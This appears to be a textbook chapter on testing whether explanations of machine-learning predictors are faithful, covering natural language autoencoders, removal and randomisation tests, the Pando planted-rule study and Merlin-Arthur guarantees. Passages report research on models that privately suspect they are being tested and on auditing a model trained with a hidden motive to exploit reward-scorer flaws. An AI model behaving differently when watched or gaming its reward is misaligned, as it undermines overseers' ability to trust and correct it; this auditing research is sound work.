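Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a more general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They consider a description which states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. The second is about what the activation does, and the reward never tests it. Replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but does not establish what the suspect did.

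The deletion experiment does not answer this objection, because every deleted claim was about the input text. Šekrst and Geld take the results to suggest that the reward measures closeness rather than truth. Deleting a false but related claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if related claims helped to approximate the activation even when they were false.

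Anthropic's best evidence on the other side comes from changing the predictor's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two outputs, and added it to the predictor's activation:

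$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". About half of the attempts produced the new rhyme, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. A more direct test, replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

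The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and appears not to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

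Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words had an effect, but argue that the vector may simply carry the content of the edit, so that the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then influence the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. They add that only the change in behaviour supports the description here, not the reconstruction score.

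This reply is persuasive, but the experiments leave open the even simpler possibility that the original description was wrong. They show only that the reconstructor can turn an English edit into a vector that changes the predictor in the expected direction. To test whether the description was correct, one could apply the same rabbit-to-mouse vector where the model has no rhyme to plan, or start from a description known to be false. If the vector worked equally well, the experiment would be evidence about the reconstructor's ability to write into the predictor, not the verbalizer's ability to read it. A random vector is too weak a comparison to settle this.

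The same doubt affects the method's best-known use, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became less common, or at least no more common, when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The experiments support the claim that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they don't show that it is a suspicion.

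Descriptions are more valuable when they lead to something people can check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. This tested their suspicion, since the data could have turned out to be clean.

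Auditing experiments give more systematic evidence. In one, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the systems that score its answers. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% of the time with other tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about these flaws, and its descriptions may have come from those weights instead of the activations. A verbalizer trained at a later layer described specific flaws but not the general motive, which is evidence against this explanation because a copy relying only on its weights should have described both.

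Šekrst and Geld propose reporting statements that identify an activation separately from statements about what it does, and marking the latter as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. To test such a hypothesis, a builder can edit the statement and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the output barely changes, the reconstruction score doesn't support the statement. If it does change, the builder can add the difference between the two outputs to the predictor's activation and compare the resulting behaviour with what the statement implies. This takes little extra work once the reconstructor exists, but the builder should also add the same vector to unrelated activations, because a vector that merely inserts the edited words would work just as well there.

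## Testing whether the explanation tracks the predictor

The builder of an explainer must check whether its explanations are right about the predictor. Tests range from counting how often the two agree, which takes minutes, to planting a known rule in the predictor and checking whether the explainer finds it. Lyu and colleagues point out that many of these tests check a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness, so failing one can rule an explanation out, while passing only makes it more credible. It therefore makes sense to run the quickest tests first.

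### Agreement on new inputs

For a surrogate, the cheapest test is fidelity on held-out inputs, compared with the score of a constant answer. For numerical outputs, a common measure includes this comparison:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)}.$$

A surrogate that matches the predictor exactly scores 1, one that always outputs the predictor's average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. With 200 test inputs, sampling error makes a measured fidelity of 90% uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

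Passing the test shows that the two models give similar outputs on inputs like those tested, but not that they use the same features. The tree that uses property ownership would pass against the bank's network, which uses years as a client. One has to change the inputs to tell the two models apart.

### Removing or keeping the named inputs

Let $R$ be the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input with $R$ removed, and $x_R$ for the input with everything except $R$ removed. Two standard scores are

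$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\big|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})\big|,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\big|f(x)-f(x_R)\big|.$$

If the explanation is right, removing $R$ should change the output a lot, and keeping only $R$ should hardly change it. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a low sufficiency score. In the bank example, changing a client's property entry doesn't change the network's output, so comprehensiveness is zero and the explanation fails this test even though it passed the fidelity test.

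A toy classifier shows why both scores are needed. Suppose it gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if the text contains "great" or "love", and 0.5 otherwise. The review is "This movie is great. I love it."

| Words the explanation names | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| movie | 0.4 | 0 |
| great | 0 | 0 |
| great, love | 0 | 0.4 |
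| every word | 0 | 0.4 |

An explanation that names only "great" gets a perfect sufficiency score, but removing that word doesn't change the prediction because "love" is still there. An explanation that names every word scores well on both sufficiency and removal but explains nothing, so explanations have to name the same number of words to be compared fairly.

The main weakness of these scores is that removal creates unnatural inputs. A text with most of its words blanked out is unlike anything in the predictor's training data, so the output may change simply because the text is nonsense, regardless of which words are missing. Lyu and colleagues consider this problem more serious for language than for images, since deleting a word can ruin a sentence but deleting a pixel barely affects a picture.

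An experiment on legal texts suggests how large the effect can be. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which human rights a court case concerns. To reduce stereotyping, they then retrained it with a penalty that pushed apart the model's internal vectors for pairs of opposite words. To measure sufficiency, they kept the tokens with the highest SHAP values and replaced the rest with a mask symbol.

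| Share of tokens kept | Sufficiency without the penalty | Sufficiency with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty made sufficiency worse in all five training runs, while comprehensiveness barely changed. When El Kacemi and colleagues paired the words at random, classification performance was nearly unchanged (an $F_1$ score of 0.657 against 0.661), but sufficiency worsened by about the same amount. They conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful, and they leave open whether the model's reasoning changed.

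Another possibility, given the table, is that the score depends mostly on how each model responds to an input made up largely of mask symbols. If the kept tokens determined the prediction, keeping ten per cent of a full-length input (about 51 tokens) should bring the output closer to the original than keeping one per cent (about five). Without the penalty it made no difference, and with the penalty it moved the output further away. The rankings were also rough, because El Kacemi and colleagues estimated SHAP values for up to 512 tokens from only 128 perturbed samples, although integrated gradients gave a change in the same direction. A builder should be wary of comparing these scores between predictors, and should always compare the named tokens with the same number of random ones on the same predictor.

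ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to avoid unnatural inputs. It deletes the top-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how far accuracy falls. Lyu and colleagues report that image classifiers stayed fairly accurate even after losing 90% of their input features, which suggests that much of the drop in tests without retraining comes from the unnatural inputs. But the retrained model is not the predictor being explained. If the bank deleted the feature "years as a client" and retrained, the new network would rely on property ownership instead and remain accurate. ROAR would then rate the deleted feature as unimportant, although the original network used nothing else.

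Removal tests are also circular, which is a more basic problem. They treat the effect of deleting features as the truth, but deleting features is itself an explanation method, so the tests favour explainers that work by deletion. Lyu and colleagues also cite work showing that a search algorithm can optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness directly, so a high score may reflect only how extensive the search was.

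### Randomising the predictor's weights

An explanation of a predictor should change when the predictor does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this for saliency maps, which show attributions as a heat map over an image. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. For the linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient explanation is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. A companion test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

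The results caused some alarm. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the network had learned real labels or random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed. This method is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

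*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed what these failures meant, finding that whether a method passes depends on the images. It built tasks in which each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The images likely matter because a single digit on a blank background leaves a method almost nothing else to highlight, so its maps for trained and random networks look alike even if the method works.

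The choice of similarity measure also matters. Adebayo and colleagues used rank correlations, a structural image-similarity index and a comparison of edge patterns. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that some of these measures distinguished between maps that looked nearly identical.

Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. An explainer that reported $(w_2,w_1)$ for the linear model, with the features swapped, would pass but be wrong whenever the weights differed. The test is also nearly uninformative for LIME and KernelSHAP because they compute explanations from the predictor's outputs. Randomizing the weights changes those outputs, so the explanations almost have to change.

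The randomisation test is more useful for trained explainers, with some adaptation. The builder first has to retrain a selector such as L2X on the randomised predictor's outputs. If the selector still picks the same words, they reflect the text and not the predictor. For a verbalizer, the builder can randomise the layers before the one it reads. If its descriptions remain just as sensible, they probably don't come from the activations.

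### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation that describes how a predictor works should help someone predict the predictor's outputs, a property researchers call simulatability. A person or another model can act as the simulator, but Lyu and colleagues think it most rigorous to derive the predictions directly from the explanation, because a simulator adds abilities and errors of its own.

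Simulators are also open to label leakage, where the explanation gives away the answer without explaining it. For example, if a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and its explanations contain "not" whenever the answer is "contradiction", a simulator can score well by looking for that word. One remedy is to show the simulator explanations only during its training, then test it on new inputs without them. Another is to give equal weight to the explanations that leak the answer and those that don't.

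Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, removed the simulator altogether. They turn each explanation into a predictor by a fixed recipe, fitting nothing except a constant. Their simplest case is the partial dependence plot (PDP), a curve that shows the predictor's average output when one feature takes a given value and the others keep the values in the data. Shift each curve $c_j$ so that it averages zero, read it at the new input's value, and add up the readings:

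$$g(x)=\bar f+\sum_j c_j(x_j),$$

where $\bar f$ is the predictor's average output. The score is the $R^2$ between $g$ and the predictor on held-out records. Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that builds curves from changes in output over narrow intervals, needs no further work. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer sort the training records into 20 bins by a feature's value, average the feature's attributions in each bin, and join the averages into a curve.

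In the earlier example, the predictor multiplies two fair coin flips, and its average output is $1/4$. Fixing one coin at 1 raises the average to $1/2$, and fixing it at 0 lowers it to 0, so each curve equals $+1/4$ at 1 and $-1/4$ at 0.

| Coins | Predictor | Rebuilt from the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

Every error has size $1/4$, so the mean squared error is $1/16$. The predictor's variance is $3/16$, which gives $R^2=2/3$. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the coins.

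Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, no sum of one-feature curves can summarize a predictor better than the summed PDP curves. In that case, a pure interaction averages to zero when any single feature is held fixed, so no one-feature curve can capture any part of it. A low score then means that the predictor isn't additive, and switching to another additive explanation won't help. The proof fails when features depend on one another, because a PDP averages the predictor's output over combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur.

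The methods were tested on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with four types of predictor, including random forests and neural networks. The table gives average scores on the real data.

| Source of the curves | $R^2$, nothing fitted | $R^2$ after shuffling each curve's values | $R^2$ with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
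| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |
| The predictor's average output in each bin | not reported | not reported | 0.781 |

Shuffling a curve's values matches its effects to the wrong feature values and pushes the scores below zero, as expected if the test depends on the explanation's content. LIME improves most when a regression rescales its curves, which suggests that its coefficients are informative but too small.

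SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are related, but lost to it on all five synthetic designs with independent features, though by only 0.005 on average. The coin example shows why the methods nearly tie when features are independent. Averaging the Shapley values for one coin gives $+1/4$ and $-1/4$ again, so SHAP can only give a noisy estimate of the curve that PDP computes directly.

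Fitted weights also help check for dependence between features. If the features are independent, the weights should not improve the $R^2$ on new data. In the synthetic designs with a correlation of 0.85 between features, they raised the $R^2$ by 59% for neural networks and by 3.9% for random forests. A clear gain therefore suggests that dependence may have distorted the PDP curves, but the size of the gain is a poor measure of how strong the dependence is.

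The bottom row of the table uses no explanation method, only the predictor's average output at each feature value. Selbæk and Hammer included it to make sure that the binning wasn't responsible for the results. Its score is lower than those of SHAP, ALE and PDP but higher than LIME's fitted score, although they write that it loses to every explanation. Even SHAP scores only about 0.04 higher than a simple plot of these averages. A builder who reports an $R^2$ of 0.8 for an explanation should also report this comparison.

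SHAP attributions can also reveal the predictor's output, because the attributions for a record add up to that output minus the baseline. A test that predicts new cases from the totals of nearby records therefore uses the predictor's own outputs. Selbæk and Hammer show that made-up attributions with the same totals would score identically.

Passing the test shows that the explanation contains enough information to reproduce most of the predictor's outputs on similar data. It doesn't show that the explanation identifies the right feature, since a curve for property ownership would predict the outputs of the bank's network almost perfectly. Inputs that separate property ownership from the feature the network actually uses would expose the mistake, but Lyu and colleagues note that it is hard to produce many good examples of this kind. The test also reveals little about individual SHAP or LIME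 explanations, because averaging them into curves discards any differences between two clients with the same savings.

On the classification datasets, Selbæk and Hammer also compared how well each model predicts the true outcome. They used AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The complex predictors, on average | 0.917 |
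| Readable additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

They take this as modest support for pairing a complex predictor with an explainer, which keeps the extra accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the readable model. By their own account, though, the remaining gap between the complex predictors and the additive models consists of interactions, which these explanations can't express. The figures therefore also support the opposite view, since the explanation leaves out the part of the predictor that justified using it.

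### Testing the metrics themselves

Anyone who scores explanations with a metric should know whether it gives good explanations better scores than bad ones. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values. They then counted how often each metric gave the intact version the better score, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Metric | What it measures | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
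|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether attributions match the output changes when groups of features are replaced | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| $R^2$ of the rebuilt predictor | Whether the explanation reproduces the outputs | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes under tiny changes to the input | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | How far attributions miss the output changes under small random changes | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
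| Sparseness | How concentrated the attributions are | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How spread out the attributions are | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Infidelity detects noise but not shuffling. Suppose a correct curve assigns effects of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 to low, medium and high savings. Shuffling might change these to 0.2, −0.2 and 0. The effects have the same sizes but belong to the wrong amounts of savings. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity mostly tests the sizes of effects. This would explain a score near 50%, but not why the metric rated the shuffled version better about two times in three.

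Complexity and sparseness metrics give damaged explanations better scores at every level of damage. They measure how concentrated the attributions are, on the theory that an explanation with a few large attributions is easier to read. Noise tends to increase one feature's share of the credit and reduce the others'. If two features each deserve half the credit and noise changes the split to 90% and 10%, the explanation looks simpler and its score improves. A builder can still use these metrics to judge readability, but a good score is not evidence that the explanation is faithful to the predictor.

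The test covers only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include. Max-sensitivity did well because noise and shuffling make curves jagged, but an explainer that gave every applicant the same explanation would get a perfect score on it. Lyu and colleagues advise against using such stability to measure faithfulness, since an unstable explanation may correctly describe an unstable predictor. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that damaging curves may favor metrics computed from curves, including their own, which did only about as well as faithfulness correlation. Swapping the curves of two correlated features would be a useful addition because it imitates the mistake in the bank example.

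### Planting a rule whose truth is known

All these tests lack a correct explanation to compare against, but researchers can create one by controlling what the predictor learns. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment that assigns random labels to film reviews, then changes every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model that beats chance on this data must be using the articles, so an explanation that attributes its predictions to "wonderful" is wrong.

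*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. It trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden decision trees. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's brand, price and mileage, and each tree used between one and four of them. A third of the models also learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

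In the explainer's first step, GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote a rule. In the second, GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of those inputs on which GPT-4.1 correctly predicted the model's decision. In some runs, GPT-5.1 instead received the model's own explanation, which Zhong and colleagues obtained by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because".

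| Information added to the ten examples | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own words | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

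Reading the model's explanation worked better than any internal tool when the explanation was true, and slightly worse than using the examples alone when it was false. The loss may have been small because GPT-5.1 could check the explanation against ten decisions. A rejected applicant has only one decision to check it against and would be easier to mislead.

The two gradient-based tools added roughly three to five points when the model gave no explanation or a false one. Relevance patching, which uses a modified form of the gradient, was the better of the two. The other three tools gave no reliable improvement: the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words; a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features with short descriptions; and circuit tracing, which follows chains of such features to the output. For models with true explanations, circuit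 tracing scored 2.3 points lower than the examples alone.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues measured what each tool's importance score for each field depended on. They used the five two-valued fields of 80 car-purchase models.

| Tool | Variation due to which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
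| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A logit-lens score varies a good deal with whether the field is "brand" or "colour", but almost not at all with whether the model's decision depends on that field. The activations represent the whole input, including fields that don't affect the decision, and the logit lens picks up that representation. A gradient measures how the output responds to a field, which is much closer to what the test requires. The sparse-autoencoder score reflects none of the three factors, so it must vary for other reasons. Verbalizers, which the study did not include, could also pick up fields that the model represents but does not use.

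For rules with four fields, every language-model explainer scored between 56% and 61%, not far above guessing. Relevance patching helped identify the right fields in these rules. It scored 56.7% on a measure that combines finding the true fields with avoiding the others, compared with 34.0% for the examples alone. But predicting a decision also requires the thresholds and the order of the branches. An AI agent that spent about 25 hours trying 78 improved explainers gained only one or two more points.

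Zhong and colleagues designed the study around a mistake that is easy to make when evaluating tools. If a model would reveal its rule when asked, an investigator with an internal tool may succeed without any help from the tool. They prove that a tool's gain in the best achievable accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's decision, given the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. If these already determine the decision, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. The fair comparison is therefore with someone who has the same examples and can ask the same questions, and not with someone who has nothing.

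The planted rules favour gradient-based tools, because the rules concern named fields in the input and gradients assign importance to the input. The tools might rank differently on a rule about something the model has to infer, such as whether a customer is lying. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with the small size of the models.

### A short test protocol

Lyu and colleagues recommend combining several tests, and favour checks such as weight randomisation, prediction from the explanation, and planted truths. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise argues that no single metric suffices for every task. Removal tests are also worth including, despite their faults, because they take few resources to run and catch errors that fidelity misses.

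Before starting, the builder should set the pass marks and try each metric on a shuffled explanation. A metric that scores the shuffled version higher has to go. The tests can then follow in this order:

1. **Fidelity.** Compare the surrogate with the predictor on new inputs, separately for each class. Stop if it misses most of the decisions that people will ask about, such as rejections.
2. **Removal.** Remove the named inputs, then the same number of random ones, using at least two kinds of replacement. Stop if the named inputs matter no more than the random ones.
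3. **Randomisation.** Randomise the predictor's weights and run the explainer again, retraining it first if it is a selector. Stop if the explanations stay the same.
4. **Prediction.** Use the explanation to predict the predictor on new inputs, including some that separate features which usually go together. Stop if this works no better than using the same examples without the explanation.
5. **Planted rule.** Train a copy of the predictor to follow a known rule, and add a tempting false lead. Stop if the explainer misses the rule or reports the false lead.

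If the test stops at any step, the system should not present these explanations to users as the reasons for its decisions. A verbalizer has no fidelity to measure, so a judge model can replace the first step by checking the factual claims against the source text. The planted rule should be about as complicated as the behaviour the explainer will have to describe, because in *Pando* nearly every explainer did well on one-field rules and none did well on four-field rules.

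## What can be proved about an explainer

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs that nobody tried, as long as its assumptions hold. The weakest guarantees bound how often an explainer and a predictor disagree on average, and they need only random samples. The strongest guarantees show that a few feature values fix the predictor's output for every input in a region. These need access to the predictor's weights, and so much computation that they work only for fairly small networks.

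### Bounds from random samples

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the predictor on all 1,000 inputs drawn at random from the population where the bank will use it. If the true disagreement rate were $p$, the chance of finding no disagreements would be $(1-p)^{1000}$. This is below 5% for any $p$ above about 0.3%, so the builder can be 95% confident that the models disagree on no more than about 0.3% of inputs. In general, $n$ inputs without a disagreement give a bound of about $3/n$. If the models had disagreed on 10 of the 1,000 inputs, the bound would be about 1.7%.

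The calculation is valid regardless of how either model works, as long as the inputs are independent draws and the builder didn't use them to fit or choose the surrogate. A builder who tries 20 surrogates on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps one that never disagrees can only claim a bound of about 0.6%, because each of the 20 had a chance to pass by luck.

The bound also holds only for the population sampled. If a network approves 95% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50 rejections. Perfect agreement on those 50 shows only that the disagreement rate among rejected applicants is below about 6%. To get a bound of 0.3% for them, the builder has to sample 1,000 rejected applicants. If the bank starts lending in another country, the old bound does not cover the new applicants.

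Many explainers make no predictions of their own, so there is no disagreement to count. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that don't need any. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation for input $x$, and let $x'$ be another random input:

$$\text{consistency}=\Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\big],$$
$$\text{sufficiency}=\Pr\big[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ also applies to }x'\big].$$

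For example, suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah", with the explanation that it contains a zebra. Consistency compares this photograph with the others that received the same explanation. Sufficiency compares it with every photograph that contains a zebra, including any whose label was explained by a baobab tree instead.

For a surrogate tree, the two measures are equal because each input reaches exactly one leaf. Both are stricter than fidelity. If the predictor gives the same class to 90% of the inputs at a leaf, the tree's fidelity there is 90%, but the predictor gives two random inputs from the leaf the same class only $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of the time.

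To estimate either measure, one draws $n$ inputs, explains them all, and checks how often inputs with matching explanations have the same prediction. An input without a match counts as zero. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most

$$\frac4n+\Big(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Big)^2,$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the share of inputs that receive explanation $\pi$, and $q(\pi)$ is the share that count as a match for it. The sum is large when many explanations are too rare to find a match in the sample. For any tree with 16 leaves, a little over 400 inputs bring the bound down to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points. The same paper has a simpler formula that uses only the number of different explanations, but for this tree it asks for about 110,000 inputs, so the full bound is worth the extra effort.

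Consistency cannot be checked this way if an explainer never gives the same explanation twice. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on every finite sample, although one has perfect consistency and the other has a consistency of 0.5. In practice, SHAP has perfect consistency because its attributions add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same attributions must have the same output. Yet its estimated consistency on six data sets was between 0 and 0.03, because almost no two records had exactly the same attributions. Rounding the attributions more coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95 on census data but left it at 0 on chess positions.

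The paper calls the two measures faithfulness, but they bound something closer to fidelity. The tree that uses property ownership would score nearly perfectly on both when compared with the bank's network.

Consistency scores, like fidelity, depend on the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, the most consistent explainer was Anchors, a method that searches for if-then rules by sampling, in one group and SHAP in the other.

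### Bounding what a selector can hide

A selector can report the answer through its choice of meaningless features, so a high accuracy doesn't show that the selected features are informative. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, prove a bound on how far this can go. They train three networks, with names from a protocol in the theory of interactive proofs:

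- Merlin, the helpful selector, picks features that lead to the right class.
- Morgana, the hostile selector, picks features that lead to a wrong class.
- Arthur, the second predictor, receives one selection without knowing which selector it came from. He answers with a class or with "don't know".

Arthur might have to tell boats from islands in pictures that all contain both sea and sky. If Merlin signals boats with the sea and islands with the sky, Morgana can fool Arthur by showing him the sky in a picture of a boat. Training penalises this mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" when shown only sea or sky, and Merlin has to show the boat.

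Two error rates, which anyone can measure on test data, determine how far to trust the selections. Within each class, let $\epsilon_c$ be the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's selection, and $\epsilon_s$ the share for which Morgana gets him to give the wrong one. For each rate, we use the higher of the class values. Completeness is $1-\epsilon_c$, and soundness is $1-\epsilon_s$.

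The quantity that Wäldchen and colleagues bound is average precision. Take a random input, note the features that Merlin selects, and find all the other inputs that contain the same features. Precision is the share of these that belong to the same class. For two equally common classes, uninformative features have a precision of 0.5. The theorem states that

$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+r\,\epsilon_s/B},\qquad r=\frac{\kappa}{\alpha},$$

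where $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. Everything then depends on $r$. With both error rates at 5% and two equally common classes, the bound is:

| $r$ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.11 |

A precision of 0.90 means that the features provide at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the class. At a precision of 0.61, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.03 bits, and at 0.11 the guarantee is useless.

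The number $\alpha$ measures how often Morgana gets Arthur to name a class wrongly, relative to how often Merlin gets him to name it correctly, among inputs that contain a feature Merlin could use to indicate that class. If Morgana is a weak network that misses chances to fool Arthur, $\alpha$ is small, and a low $\epsilon_s$ is no evidence that Merlin's features are informative. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be reasonably large if Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin.

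The number $\kappa$, which they call asymmetric feature correlation, describes an awkward property of the data. Their example has 14 pictures, showing six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Six pictures with one object each | One picture with six objects |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit | All six fish |

Each fish appears once in each class, and so does each fruit, so no single object is informative. However, Merlin can show a fish to indicate class A and a fruit to indicate class B. This code works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the two crowded ones. Both error rates are only $1/7$, but the precision is 0.5. Here $\kappa=6$, because the objects that are spread over six pictures in one class are all in a single picture in the other. The theorem therefore guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is below the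 actual 0.5.

For real data, nobody knows $\kappa$. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of possible selections from one input, but for arbitrary sets of pixels in a 784-pixel image that number is $2^{784}$. They conjecture that a code like the one with the fish would be computationally hard for Merlin to find. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) extend the method to larger images by having the selectors choose from a list of concepts that a separate frozen network extracts. They concede that it is generally impossible to estimate $\kappa$ or $\alpha$ from data, and they use the theory to motivate their design rather than measuring these quantities. Anyone who quotes the bound as a guarantee should therefore state the value of $r$ that it assumes.

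In a small table of data with 14 features, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them, so a computer can try them all and play Morgana perfectly. $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are then unnecessary. If the best possible Arthur fails on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on a set containing at least $1-\epsilon$ of the data. In the example, this set is the 12 pictures with a single object. The guarantee covers most of the inputs but not the whole population.

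In a small experiment on census data, the researchers trained a system to accept only men while penalising Merlin for showing the feature "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin hid the use of sex by showing "education" for men and "working hours" for women. With Morgana and a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed "sex" again. A heavier penalty stopped this but reduced accuracy to 45%, so the system could no longer discriminate.

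They had first removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the data because these correlate strongly with sex. When they kept these features, Merlin could use them instead. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the features are informative about the class, whether or not they cause it.

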